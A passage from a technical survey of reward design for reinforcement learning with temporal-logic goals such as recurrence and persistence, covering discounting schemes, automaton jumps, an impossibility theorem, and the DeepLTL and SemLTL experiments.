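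The slight discount makes the gaps between visits matter again. Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. With these settings, and with the visit at the end of each block of 100 steps, option C is worth about 0.910, only just above A's 0.9. If a held at one step in 200 instead, C would be worth about 0.834, and the agent would wrongly choose A. A designer who expects rare visits therefore has to move γ still closer to 1.

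These settings were good enough for their own tests. In one, a simulated robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, while avoiding a danger zone and alerting an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton had 47 states and the product had 940. After 100,000 practice runs, the robot had learned to go back and forth between the baby and the charger.

### Charging for failures

The same construction works for persistence if the failures are marked instead. Each visit to ¬a ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent then receives a charge of 1. Visits to a carry no charge and never end the run. The expected charge is the probability that the run ends, and the agent tries to minimise it. Hahn and colleagues' 2022 impossibility proof uses the underlying reversal, in which an agent that maximises the negative of a reward that correctly encodes a goal learns to bring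 about the goal's complement. They also list Büchi and co-Büchi among the conditions that allow rewards of this kind. The charges below, like the earlier figures, come from direct calculation.

| Option | Charge, ζ = 0.9 | Charge, ζ = 0.99 | Charge, ζ = 0.999 | Probability of violating FG a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.995 | 0.395 | 0.049 | 0 |

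The choice between A and B is now correct for every ζ. Option B fails only once in a hundred steps, but it fails infinitely often, so its run ends with probability 1. Payments and charges also no longer have to add up to 1, as B's payment of 0.99 and charge of 0.01 did with average reward. B now earns the full payment of 1 under the payment scheme for recurrence and incurs the full charge of 1 under the charge scheme for persistence.

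Option D is certain to satisfy persistence, but the run may end during the 50 opening failures, so its expected charge is 1 − ζ⁵⁰. This is below A's charge of 0.1 only if ζ is above about 0.9979. With ζ = 0.99, which might look cautious, D's expected charge is almost four times A's, so the agent gives up certain persistence for a 90 per cent chance of it.

A high enough ζ also works for persistence, as the bounds from the recurrence proof show. Let q now be the probability that ¬a occurs infinitely often, and let f be the expected number of failures before the chain settles. The expected charge lies between q and q + (1 − ζ)f. If (1 − ζ)f_max is smaller than the gap δ between the lowest q and the next lowest, a policy with the lowest q is charged less than any policy with a higher one. In the example, f_max is 50 and δ is 0.1, so the bound guarantees this for any ζ above 0.998, which is very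 close to the true threshold.

A single persistence goal therefore needs no LDBA, jump or extra state. The designer penalizes failures, and the agent does not have to declare that they are over.

The parameter ζ determines how many early failures the scheme tolerates. If ζ is close to 0, the first failure almost always ends the run, so the charge is close to the probability that a ever fails. An agent that minimises this charge is in effect pursuing the safety goal G a. As ζ rises towards 1, a finite number of failures adds less and less to the charge, and the agent's goal approaches FG a. Under the payment scheme, the goal likewise shifts from F a at low ζ to GF a at high ζ.

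*Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games (2021)* describes a scheme for parity conditions that rewards good states and gives nearly the same result. Each state has a number C, called its colour, and there are κ colours. States with odd colours give a reward of ε^(κ−C), where ε is a small positive number, and states with even colours give none. Every state multiplies the value of what follows by 1 − ε^(κ−C). For persistence, take κ = 3 and give a the colour 1 and ¬a the colour 2. A step with a then gives a reward of ε² and a discount factor of 1 − ε², while a failure gives no reward and a much heavier discount, with a factor of 1 − ε. With ε = 0.001, D is worth about 0.951, A is worth 0.9, B is worth about 0.09 and C is worth almost nothing. The values for A and D are exactly 1 minus their charges at ζ = 0.999. B is worth slightly more than it should be because the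 small discount at a-steps makes the frequency of failures matter a little.

The charge scheme also has a learning problem like the one Bozkurt and colleagues found. Where a holds forever, there are no charges and no discounting, so nothing corrects a wrong estimate. A slight discount at a-steps would help, but would again make it matter how often a fails. With ζ = 0.99 and a discount of 0.99999 at a-steps, an option in which a fails once every 10,000 steps would have a charge of about 0.087. The agent would choose this option over A, even though the option is certain to violate persistence.

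### When success is certain

The two schemes differ when some policy can succeed with probability 1. In the payment scheme, no policy can earn more than 1, and a policy earns exactly 1 only if it is certain to satisfy recurrence. If such a policy exists, maximising the payment finds one for any ζ between 0 and 1. Hahn and colleagues point this out at the end of their proof, and *Omega-Regular Reward Machines (2023)* repeats it for a reward that combines a Büchi goal with an ordinary discounted reward. Option E might earn 0.923 or 0.999, but it always earns less than C.

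The charge scheme has no such guarantee. Its lowest possible charge is 0, which a policy achieves only if a never fails, and that is a stronger requirement than persistence. Early visits cause the payment scheme to overpay only runs that fail, but they cause the charge scheme to overcharge only runs that succeed. E's undeserved payment and D's undeserved charge are both 1 − ζ⁵⁰, but only D's can make a policy that is certain to succeed score lower than one that might fail.

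The value of ζ that D needs therefore depends on how long a takes to set in. With 50 opening failures it is about 0.9979, and with 500 it is about 0.9998. No fixed ζ works for every delay. But if the environment lets the agent keep a true from the first step with certainty, the lowest charge is 0 and every ζ works.

Even for recurrence, where the guarantee holds for every ζ, some values may be impractical. Hahn and colleagues tested this in a 41-state model in which the agent chooses between two chains. One has marked transitions all the way along but ends in a region without any, so it always fails. The other has none along the way but ends in a region where marked transitions recur forever, so it succeeds with certainty. In theory, any ζ therefore separates the two chains.

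They trained an agent with Q-learning on 20,000 runs of 80 steps and averaged five experiments for each value of ζ. At low values, the estimates for the two chains were so close that the software treated them as equal and chose at random, which gave a success rate of 0.5. At higher values the rate jumped to 1. The estimate for the first chain kept falling as ζ rose, and reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999. Low values fail because ordinary learning errors easily hide the small differences they produce. If a chain has 20 marked transitions and ζ is 0.5, for example, its expected payment is only about one millionth less than 1.

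A designer can also recover the guarantee for persistence by using the LDBA and rewarding marked transitions after the jump. In option D, an agent that jumps once a holds permanently earns 1 for every ζ, while option A earns 0.9. Some tuning may still be necessary if no option is certain to succeed. In option B, the agent can jump at the start of a block of 99 a's and make 98 marked transitions before the next failure, which earns 1 − ζ⁹⁸. This is more than option A's 0.9 unless ζ is above about 0.977. Unlike the charge scheme, the LDBA doesn't require tuning ζ when persistence is achievable with certainty, but it does require the agent to learn when to jump.

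When the goal can be achieved with certainty, plain average reward favours persistence, whereas the ζ schemes favour recurrence. In a finite MDP where persistence is certain to be achievable, paying 1 for each step where a holds leads to it with no parameter to set, as long as the agent uses a memoryless policy. Such a policy averages 1 only if it is certain to settle where a never fails, because recurring failures would have a positive frequency. Recurrence has no similar guarantee under average reward, as the choice between A and C shows.

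A reward with enough memory doesn't need ζ. The reward machine of Le and colleagues rewards the agent for following a successful routine rather than for individual visits. It records which transitions the agent has seen and searches them for end components that satisfy the goal. Within such a component, it selects one action for each state and gives a reward of 1 at every step while the agent follows these actions. An agent that keeps repeating option C would eventually receive 1 at all 100 steps of each block, including the 99 without a, so C would average 1 and score higher than A.

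The machine has to prescribe actions because an agent could otherwise stay inside a good component without doing what makes it good. The cleaning robot's dock and floor together form a component that satisfies recurrence. If the machine rewarded every step inside it, the robot could earn the full reward by staying on the floor. Under Le and colleagues' rule, the rewards stop when the robot deviates from the prescribed actions, but they can resume if it discovers a new transition.

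Recording the transitions makes the machine exponentially large in general, but if the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, a machine about as large as the goal's deterministic automaton is enough. A designer who prefers the simpler charge scheme can instead keep raising ζ during training. Le and colleagues use a schedule of this kind to learn policies for average reward. They solve discounted problems with γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each more accurately than the last, and prove that, with probability 1, every solution from some k onwards is optimal. If ζ followed the same schedule in the four-option example, D would overtake A at k = 476, but an agent that did not know the length of the delay could not tell when this had happened.

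## Settling in either of two regions

Penalizing failures works for one persistence goal, but a task may have more than one place to settle. Suppose a robot may settle in either of two safe regions, with the label g0 true throughout one and g1 true throughout the other. Its goal is FG g0 ∨ FG g1, "eventually always g0, or eventually always g1". This is stricter than FG (g0 ∨ g1). If the regions share a border, a robot that walks back and forth across it forever satisfies FG (g0 ∨ g1), because it is always in one of the regions, but it fails the goal because it never settles in either.

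Some combinations of goals reduce to a single goal. FG g0 ∧ FG g1 is equivalent to FG (g0 ∧ g1), because once both labels have stopped failing, they hold together forever. Similarly, GF g0 ∨ GF g1 is equivalent to GF (g0 ∨ g1). A choice between persistence goals, such as FG g0 ∨ FG g1, doesn't reduce in this way, and neither does a requirement to meet several recurrence goals, such as GF g0 ∧ GF g1. Negating either kind of combination gives the other, since FG g0 ∨ FG g1 is false exactly when ¬g0 and ¬g1 both occur infinitely often.

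### A grid with two places to rest

Hahn and colleagues built a four-cell grid world to show what can go wrong with such a choice. The robot starts in an unlabeled cell. The other cell in its row is labeled g0, the other cell in its column is labeled g1, and the diagonal cell, which the robot must never visit, is labeled b. The full goal is therefore (FG g0 ∨ FG g1) ∧ G ¬b. In each cell the robot can rest, which keeps it there, or go, which moves it to the other cell in the same row with probability p and to the other cell in the same column with probability 1 − p.

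A simple memoryless policy is certain to succeed. The robot goes once, which takes it to g0 or g1, and then rests forever.

A robot that insists on g0 does worse. If its first move takes it to the g1 cell, it has to go again, and this second move leads to b with probability p and back to the start with probability 1 − p. Let x be its chance of ever reaching g0. Then

x = p + (1 − p)²x, so x = 1/(2 − p).

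By the same reasoning, a robot that insists on g1 succeeds with probability 1/(1 + p). For p = 1/2, both probabilities are 2/3.

### Rewarding one pair at a time

In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) proposed a reward that leads to this insistence. They started from a deterministic Rabin automaton, in which satisfying any one pair of red (bad) and green (good) transitions is enough. The grid's goal needs two pairs. In the g0 pair, steps with g0 are green and all others are red, and the g1 pair follows the same rule for g1. After a visit to b, every step is red in both pairs.

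For each pair separately, their method gives a positive reward for green and a negative reward for red, and looks for the policy with the highest discounted reward. The designer then examines the states that each policy keeps revisiting to check whether any of the policies satisfies the goal with probability 1. According to their main theorem, if some policy is certain to satisfy the goal, the method finds such a policy for at least one pair, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

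The grid is a counterexample to this. The table gives the average rewards, calculated directly, for p = 1/2 with a reward of 1 for green and −1 for red. For discount factors close to 1, the best policy for each pair is the same.

| Policy | Probability of the goal | Average reward, g0 pair | Average reward, g1 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go once, then rest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Insist on g0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1 |
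| Insist on g1 | 2/3 | −1 | 1/3 |

Each pair favours the policy that insists on its own region. The policy certain to succeed ends up in the other region half the time and is then penalised as if it had failed. A heavier penalty makes the problem worse. With a penalty of 10, the g0 pair gives "go once, then rest" an average of −4.5 and "insist on g0" about −2.7, so the gap grows from 0.33 to 1.83. Neither of the two policies the method finds passes the final check, so the designer would wrongly conclude that certain success is impossible.

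Sadigh and colleagues mistakenly assume, without proof, that a policy satisfies the goal with probability 1 only if all the sets of states in which it may settle satisfy the same pair. Their definition of success allows different runs to satisfy different pairs. Under "go once, then rest", some runs settle in g0 and the others in g1, and each run satisfies only the pair for the region where it settles.

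This problem did not arise in their own experiments, because both used automata with one pair. In one experiment, a controller set the traffic lights at two junctions. The number of vehicles on two of the roads had to stay at 30 or below from some point on, the queues on two other roads had to keep dropping to 10 or below, and one signal had a minimum green time. An automaton with 37 states and one pair expressed all of this. The theorem is false even for one pair, as the earlier grid with the green cells shows, but that failure comes from how often the agent visits good states. For a single persistence goal that the agent can certainly achieve, the 2014 reward leads to the right policy, and it can fail only once a second region is added.

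### Paying in both regions

An obvious remedy is to give a reward of 1 for every step in either region, as long as the robot has not visited b. This works on the four-cell grid, since only a policy that is certain to succeed can average a reward of 1 per step. The counterexample therefore rules out rewards for one pair at a time, but not every reward based on the two labels.

A different environment, invented for this purpose, rules out the rest. A fair coin sends the agent to one of two rooms. In the east room, it can either stay in g0 forever or alternate between g0 and g1 forever. In the west room, it can either stay in g1 forever or alternate between the two forever. The agent can satisfy FG g0 ∨ FG g1 with certainty by choosing not to alternate.

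Suppose a step with g0 earns x and a step with g1 earns y. Alternating between the two earns an average of (x + y)/2 per step. If x is larger than y, alternating earns more than staying in g1, so the agent makes the wrong choice in the west room. If y is larger, it makes the wrong choice in the east room. If they are equal, alternating earns as much as staying, so some optimal policies never settle. No values of x and y work, even if the designer knows everything about the environment.

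Discounting doesn't help, because the value of alternating still lies between the value of staying in g0 forever and the value of staying in g1 forever. This remains true if g0 and g1 have different discount factors or different chances of ending the run, so ζ schemes that depend only on the current label also fail here. The reward for a step in g1 needs to depend on whether the previous step was in g1 or g0.

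### The impossibility theorem

In a 2022 paper, Hahn and colleagues looked for a general explanation of why attempts to base rewards directly on Rabin automata had failed. They define a *memoryless reward translation* as a rule that sets the reward from the automaton's current transition and from parameters, such as ζ, that the designer may tune to the environment. The rewards must rank policies by their probability of success, up to an error that tuning can make arbitrarily small. The policy may use the state of the product, but the reward has no memory beyond the automaton's.

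The theorem also assumes that the objective, the rule for adding up rewards, is *convex*, meaning that any mixture of optimal memoryless policies is also optimal. To mix two policies, the agent tosses a coin at every step to choose which one to follow. Discounted reward is convex. A memoryless policy is optimal from every state exactly when it takes only actions with the highest long-run value in each state, and any mixture of two such policies also takes only these actions.

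The proof uses an environment in which the agent can produce any sequence of labels. In the simplest case, there is a g0 cell and a g1 cell, and the robot can stay or move at every step. "Always choose g0" and "always choose g1" each satisfy the goal with certainty from either cell, so a reward that ranks policies by their success must make both optimal. By convexity, the mixture that tosses a coin at every step to choose between g0 and g1 is also optimal. But with probability 1 this policy visits both cells infinitely often and never settles in either, so it is certain to fail even though the reward gives it the highest value.

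Average reward is not always convex, although the paper lists it among the convex objectives. Suppose the robot gets reward 1 when it stays in its cell and 0 when it moves. "Always choose g0" and "always choose g1" both average 1, because each moves at most once. A fair mixture moves half the time and averages 0.5. Under discounting, the two policies are only nearly optimal, because each loses one reward when the robot starts in the wrong cell. The proof treats mixtures of nearly optimal policies as nearly optimal too, but this does not follow from convexity, and the mixture here keeps incurring small losses.

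This reward also leads the robot to settle, because it depends on whether the robot's cell has changed. The theorem as stated therefore appears too strong. Its definition allows the reward to depend on both the old and the new state of the automaton, and an automaton that stores the last label would register every change between regions. A one-state Rabin automaton registers only the current label, and in that case the two-room calculation confirms the impossibility without any mixing argument.

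### Which combinations are affected

The general theorem concerns the sets of automaton states that a run can keep revisiting forever. If a translation exists, then joining accepting sets has to give an accepting set, and joining rejecting sets has to give a rejecting one, whenever some run can keep revisiting the whole combined set. (With marks on transitions, the same test applies to sets of transitions.)

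A single persistence goal passes because a joined set contains a failure exactly when at least one of the original sets does. A choice between two persistence goals does not pass, because "only g0 recurs" and "only g1 recurs" are both accepting, but "both recur" is rejecting. If the task is instead to visit both g0 and g1 infinitely often, the three sets have the opposite status, so joining the two rejecting sets gives an accepting one.

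These are the relevant results from Hahn and colleagues' table. The middle columns show whether a deterministic memoryless policy on the product is always enough to maximise the probability of meeting the goal, and of violating it.

| Goal or condition | Enough to meet it | Enough to violate it | Memoryless reward translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recurrence goal (Büchi) | yes | yes | yes |
| One persistence goal (co-Büchi) | yes | yes | yes |
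| All of several recurrence goals | no | yes | no |
| One of several persistence goals | yes | no | no |
| Parity | yes | yes | yes |
| Rabin | yes | no | no |

A translation exists only where both middle columns are "yes". For discounted reward, some deterministic memoryless policy is always optimal. If a correct reward existed, negating it would train an agent to violate the goal, so such a policy would have to be enough for violation too. Violating a choice between two persistence goals means making g0 and g1 each fail infinitely often, which can require memory.

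### Memory for the policy and memory for the reward

Several recurrence goals are difficult even before anyone designs a reward. Suppose a robot has to patrol two rooms connected only by a hall. A deterministic memoryless policy always makes the same choice in the hall, so the robot keeps returning to one room and never enters the other. To keep visiting both rooms under a deterministic policy, the robot has to remember which one it visited last.

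Instead of using memory, the robot can toss a coin each time it is in the hall. It then visits both rooms infinitely often with probability 1. But a discounted reward cannot make this the only optimal policy. Tossing a coin is optimal only if turning left and turning right have equal value, and in that case always turning left is optimal too. An agent that maximises the reward could therefore settle on always turning left and never enter the room on the right.

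When the robot can satisfy either of two persistence goals, its policy needs neither memory nor randomness. Once the robot is in an end component where g0 always holds, it can fix one action in each state that keeps it inside. It may then keep visiting only part of the component, but g0 still holds there. Fixing actions this way can make a patrol fail, because the robot may stop visiting one of the rooms.

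At any given moment, a robot resting in g1 looks exactly like one passing through g1 on its way back to g0. Computing the reward therefore requires memory to distinguish the two, but the best policy can ignore that memory.

### A small amount of memory is enough

For two regions, one extra automaton state provides this memory. The automaton tracks one label at a time and switches to the other whenever the tracked label does not hold.

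| State | The label it follows holds | The label it follows fails |
|---|---|---|
| following g0 | stay | switch to following g1 (marked) |
| following g1 | stay | switch to following g0 (marked) |

The acceptance condition is co-Büchi, so the marks have to stop. If g0 eventually holds forever, the automaton either keeps following g1 without another failure or switches to g0 and stays there, and the marks stop in both cases. Conversely, if the marks stop, the automaton follows one label forever and that label never fails again. This reduces the two persistence goals to a single co-Büchi condition on a larger automaton.

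In the parity notation, marked transitions are numbered 2 and all others are numbered 1. Hahn and colleagues make the same repair with three states, one numbered 2 and two numbered 1, because they number the states instead of the transitions. They note that two states are enough when the transitions are numbered, compared with one for the Rabin automaton.

The designer can apply the charge scheme for one persistence goal to the marked transitions. In the environment with the two rooms, if the automaton begins by following g0, staying in g0 produces no marks and staying in g1 produces one, so the expected charges are 0 and 1 − ζ. Alternating produces marks forever and has a charge of 1, so the agent chooses correctly in both rooms for every ζ between 0 and 1.

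On the four-cell grid, the automaton also needs a sink for visits to b, in which every transition is marked. The starting cell has neither label, so the first step produces one mark and the automaton switches to g1. "Go once, then rest" produces no further marks if the robot lands in g1 and one more if it lands in g0. For p = 1/2 and ζ = 0.99, its expected charge is about 0.015. Insisting on either region has a charge of more than 1/3, because the robot ends up in b a third of the time.

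With k regions, the automaton needs k states to cycle through the labels in a fixed order. If one label eventually holds forever, the automaton reaches it in fewer than k further switches, unless it first reaches another label that never fails again. Converting Rabin conditions in general can require many more states. Hahn and colleagues cite a known result that converting from Rabin to parity can multiply the number of states by a factorial. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem for the resulting parity automaton to reaching a target state, without requiring the transition probabilities.

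A similar cycle works for several recurrence goals. The automaton waits for g0, then for g1, and marks the transition that completes each round, which leaves one Büchi condition. Here the policy uses the memory as well. In another experiment by Sadigh and colleagues, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid had to keep visiting regions A and B while avoiding C. The automaton had a single pair, and the product had 150 states, or six for each cell. The learned policy was deterministic, but in some cells it could choose different actions depending on the automaton's state. On the patrol, the robot would use that state to choose which room to visit next.

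A designer can let the agent choose which Rabin pair to pursue instead of letting the automaton switch by itself. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) does this for environments that may work against the agent. Its method rewards a single pair directly. For several pairs, it links copies of the product, one per pair, so that the current copy records the agent's choice. Against an opponent, this gives only a lower bound on the probability of success.

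An LDBA also lets the agent choose between g0 and g1, with separate jumps for committing to each. Hahn and colleagues tested their Büchi-based reward on the four-cell grid, using a four-state automaton. The agent learned a policy that satisfies the goal with probability 1, and a model checker with full access to the grid confirmed this.

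## Letting a learning agent choose when to commit

An LDBA leaves the agent to decide both when and where to commit. For a single persistence goal, FG a, the agent only has to decide when. It must jump from "wait" to "committed" at some step after which a never fails. A learning agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to find such a step by trial and error.

### The jump as an action

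*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) describes the usual construction. In a product state (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the automaton's, the agent has its ordinary actions plus an extra action ε for each jump the automaton allows. An ordinary action moves the environment according to its transition probabilities and the automaton according to the label of s. The action ε changes q from "wait" to "committed" and leaves s unchanged. Since q is part of the state, a memoryless policy on the product can depend on whether the agent has already jumped. The learning program only needs to update q after each step, so it doesn't have to build the whole product.

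In the earlier table, the automaton could jump only while reading an a. Here the jump reads no letter, so the agent can also jump while a is false, in which case the next ordinary action sends the automaton to the sink.

Rewards follow the ζ scheme, and the marked transitions are the steps after the jump where a holds. Steps before the jump give no reward, even if a holds.

In option A from the earlier comparison, a holds forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails forever. In option D, a fails for 50 steps and then holds forever. The table shows how D's value depends on the jump. The values in the middle column are the same for every ζ between 0 and 1. In the last column, an ordinary discount of 0.99 per step replaces ζ, scaled so that an immediate jump is worth 1 if a holds forever. These figures, and those for options A to D and the doorway below, again come from direct calculation.

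| Option and time of the jump | Value with ζ | Value with ordinary discount |
|---|---|---|
| A, at once if a holds | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D, during the 50 failures | 0 | 0 |
| D, as soon as the failures end | 1 | 0.605 |
| D, 100 steps after the failures end | 1 | 0.221 |
| D, never | 0 | 0 |

With ζ alone, jumping late does not reduce the reward. This helps an agent that needs time to be sure, but it also creates a tie between jumping and waiting. Once a holds for good in option D, jumping now is worth 1, and so is waiting one more step, because the agent can still jump afterwards. An agent that always breaks the tie in favour of waiting never jumps and earns 0.

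Hahn and colleagues noticed the same problem in their 2018 work on Büchi-based rewards. Their example is a single state with two actions, only one of which makes a marked transition. Both actions have value 1, so the values alone do not identify a good policy. Their software, Mungojerrie, therefore chooses at random among the actions with the highest value. In option D, an agent that follows this rule never jumps during the failures, because jumping is then worth 0 and waiting is worth 1. Once the failures are over, it jumps with probability one half at each step, so it waits one extra step on average.

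### What discounting does to waiting

An ordinary discount breaks the tie because it makes a later jump worth less. But it also brings back the tuning problem that the LDBA had removed. With a discount of 0.99, the 50-step wait puts D below A, as it did without the automaton. Using ζ together with the discount does not help, because ζ then lowers both values by the same factor.

D has the higher value only if the discount factor is above about 0.9979. This is the same threshold as for ζ in the charge scheme, because each opening failure multiplies D's value by the discount factor, just as it multiplied D's chance of escaping a charge by ζ.

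Discounting can also make the agent jump too soon. Suppose that a currently holds, and that the agent can either jump now, with a 90 per cent chance that a never fails again, or wait until that is certain. Jumping now is worth at least 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting 11 steps for certainty is worth only 0.895, so the agent jumps now.

Jackermeier and Abate discuss a remedy called *eventual discounting*, which they take from Voloshin and colleagues (2023). It discounts only the visits to accepting states and not the steps between them, as in the discounted version of the ζ scheme. They also derive a bound on the error. For a single task and a discount factor γ, the policy with the highest reward falls short of the best possible probability of success by at most

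2 log(1/γ) × O,

where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits, under any policy, in runs that fail. For a persistence goal, these are the marked steps between a bad jump and the next failure of a.

In option B, a holds at 99 of every 100 steps, so an agent that jumps right after a failure collects 99 accepting visits before the next failure. If the choice is between A and B, the bound rules out B once 2 log(1/γ) × 99 is below 0.9, which requires γ above about 0.9955. The true threshold is about 0.977, so the bound is stricter than necessary. A learner also could not calculate the bound in advance, since O depends on the environment.

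For persistence, eventual discounting differs from ordinary discounting only before the jump. After the jump, every step where a holds is an accepting visit, so both methods discount every step. With a discount factor of 0.998, a run in which a fails 1,000 steps after the jump still earns about 86 per cent of the reward of a run in which a never fails. For recurrence, the two methods differ throughout the run because there are always gaps between visits.

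Jackermeier and Abate nevertheless train their agent with an ordinary discount. Eventual discounting gives the same return whether a policy reaches its target in ten steps or ten thousand, and they prefer the faster policy even if it succeeds slightly less often. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues make the same choice in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) because they find that ordinary discounting gives a better training signal. They use a factor of 0.94 in a small grid world and 0.998 in a robot simulation. With 0.998, option D is worth 0.905, barely more than A. If D began with 500 failures instead of 50, it would be worth only 0.37. It is sensible to want a robot to be fast, but an agent trained this way may give up a safe region that takes a long time to reach for a risky one nearby.

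### Learning from failed jumps

Because an early jump cannot be undone, an agent that tries actions at random at the start of training may never see a successful jump.

Suppose an exploring agent jumps with probability 0.05 at each step while waiting. In option D, it gets through the 50 failures without jumping in about 7.7 per cent of its attempts. With 500 failures, it would do so in fewer than one attempt in 100 billion.

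Jackermeier and Abate prevent the most obvious errors by removing ε from the available actions whenever the current label would send the automaton straight to the sink. For FG a, the agent therefore cannot jump while a is false. The rule never blocks a jump that could have succeeded, and it solves option D completely because the first jump it allows is correct.

It does not solve the earlier example of the safe area with a doorway, where a holds but the robot slips back outside half the time. With ζ = 0.99, jumping in the doorway is worth 0.505 and waiting until the robot reaches the interior is worth 1, so the agent will favour waiting once it has estimated these values well.

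Abate and colleagues give a reward of −1 when the automaton reaches a sink, so that the agent can learn from unsuccessful attempts too. This penalty does little to discourage rash jumps. Each accepting step earns 1, so with a discount of 0.998, staying in the right place forever is worth 500. If the alternative is never to jump, the agent gains from any jump with more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of succeeding, even if a failed jump earns nothing before the penalty. The agent instead learns to wait because of the prospect of a better jump later.

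### Late payments and short episodes

Training usually takes place in *episodes*, finite stretches after which the environment starts again. In the original ζ scheme, an episode may end before the agent is rewarded for a correct jump, and this happens more often when ζ is raised to make the reward more accurate. If an episode of option D lasts 80 steps, only 30 remain after the failures end. The reward arrives within those 30 steps in 26 per cent of episodes with ζ = 0.99, and in 3 per cent with ζ = 0.999.

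The reward shaping that Hahn and colleagues proposed in 2020 gives a reward one step after a correct jump. Their paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how much faster an agent learns.

A drawback of the shaped reward for persistence is that it also rewards a wrong jump for as long as *a* happens to hold. In the doorway, jumping earns 1 immediately, while waiting earns nothing yet. An agent learns to wait only by comparing long-run totals. For ζ = 0.99, these are 50.5 for jumping in the doorway and 100 for waiting until the robot is inside.

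Short episodes can also hide failures. Suppose that in option B the failure comes at the last step of each block of 100, and that training episodes last 80 steps. An agent that jumps at the start never sees a fail. These are the expected totals within one episode, with shaped payments and ζ = 0.99:

| Option | Payments in 80 steps | Probability of FG a |
|---|---|---|
| B, jumping at the start | 55.2 | 0 |
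| A, jumping at the start if a holds | 49.7 | 0.9 |
| D, jumping when the failures end | 26.0 | 1 |

The rewards rank the three options in exactly the wrong order. Besides the rewards in an episode, Q-learning uses an estimate of what would follow the last step. But if every episode starts at the beginning of a block, the agent never experiences steps 81 to 100, and nothing corrects its estimates for them.

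Longer episodes fix this example, but any fixed length has the same weakness in some environment. Starting episodes from different states would also help, if the designer can place the agent in them.

### Small models with an exact check

Hahn and colleagues ran their early experiments in environments small enough for a computer to check the results exactly. One was "deferred", the 41-state model with two chains. Its automaton has only one state, so there is no jump. The experiment tested whether the agent could tell marks that eventually stop from marks that keep recurring, which an agent also has to do after jumping, but it did not test the timing of a jump.

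The four-cell grid with two resting places did require a jump, but timing it was easy because the robot can stay wherever its first move takes it. Any jump after that move succeeds if it commits to the right region.

These were two of 21 models, the largest of which had 122 states before the automaton was added. In each case, a model checker with full access to the model confirmed the probability of success that the agent had learned. Once the policy is fixed, the checker can calculate this probability for infinite runs without running the policy, by working out where the resulting Markov chain may settle, whether marked transitions recur there and how likely the chain is to get there.

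### Networks that follow new instructions

An agent can only store a separate value for every state and action in a small environment. In larger ones, *deep reinforcement learning* uses a neural network to choose actions and estimate values. The two recent methods described here train one network for many tasks, then give it formulas it was not trained on.

DeepLTL, the method of Jackermeier and Abate, searches the automaton for paths that lead to an accepting state and back to a state already on the path. It turns each path into a sequence of labels to reach and labels to avoid. The network takes a sequence as input, and the agent follows the sequence with the highest estimated value.

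For the goal (FG a) ∨ F b, for example, on one path the automaton accepts once b occurs, whatever happens afterwards. On another path, it jumps and then requires a at every step. The agent compares its estimates for the two paths to decide whether to look for b or commit to a. If it chooses the second path in an environment with continuous movements, the network outputs a probability of jumping as well as a movement.

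These sequences are infinite, so the program cuts them off after k accepting visits. For FG a, this reduces the part after the jump to "a holds for k steps in a row". No finite streak establishes persistence, as the attempt to recognise FG a by counting consecutive a's showed. The agent mitigates this at test time by choosing its sequence again from the automaton's current state, so it can keep aiming for another k steps. But the network's estimate of a sequence covers only those k steps and doesn't account for later failures.

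Abate and colleagues developed a second method, SemLTL, which avoids searching the whole automaton. Each automaton state has a formula describing what remains to be done, and the program builds a state only when the agent might need it. For tasks that combined visiting five zones in order with staying in another, the automaton had 34 states on average, of which the program built about seven.

A jump changes the formula for the remaining task, for example from FG y to G y. One of the network's inputs estimates how much a given label would help or harm the task. To calculate it, the program replaces each temporal part of the formula with a yes-or-no variable and measures how much the label changes the share of assignments that make the formula true. That share starts at 0.5 for both FG y and G y. A step without y leaves it at 0.5 for FG y but reduces it to 0 for G y, so the input is 0 before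 the jump and −0.5 after it. The network then scores each available jump and the option of staying in the current automaton state, and these scores determine how likely each choice is.

### Results for staying and for patrolling

On recurrence tasks, DeepLTL did better than GCRL-LTL, which the DeepLTL paper describes as the only earlier method for unseen tasks that could handle infinite runs. The paper compared the two on six tasks in three environments, using five separately trained networks and 500 test episodes for each task. The score was the average number of completed rounds of the required targets. DeepLTL scored higher on all six tasks, including 17.84 against 6.74 in one grid-world task and 1.71 against 1.31 in the robot task with the fewest rounds.

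The 2026 experiments of Abate and colleagues allow a comparison between persistence and recurrence. They used a simulated robot on a walled plane with eight coloured zones. The robot senses the zones with lidar, which measures distances, and controls its own acceleration and turning. Training took 300 million steps in episodes of 1,000 steps, and test episodes lasted 5,000 steps. Each result again averages five training runs with 500 test episodes each.

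Their persistence tasks required the robot to visit four or five zones in order and eventually stay in a given zone forever. They did not use these tasks in their grid world because the agent there has to move at every step and so cannot stay anywhere. The patrol tasks let the robot choose among several sequences of zones to complete again and again, while avoiding something throughout.

The table gives the average number of visits to accepting states in a test episode, followed by the reported spread.

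| Task | Goal | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit four zones and stay in another | persistence | 703 ± 745 | 2,763 ± 482 |
| Visit five zones and stay in another | persistence | 914 ± 862 | 2,503 ± 497 |
| Keep visiting two zones | recurrence | 17.66 ± 8.29 | 24.10 ± 11.74 |
| Patrol sequences of three zones | recurrence | 5.27 ± 2.75 | 9.17 ± 1.61 |
| Patrol sequences of five zones | recurrence | 2.13 ± 1.45 | 2.44 ± 0.44 |

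A robot on patrol makes one accepting visit per completed round, while a robot that has jumped makes one at every step it spends in the right zone. The much higher scores for persistence therefore do not show that it was easier, and scores can be compared only between methods on the same task.

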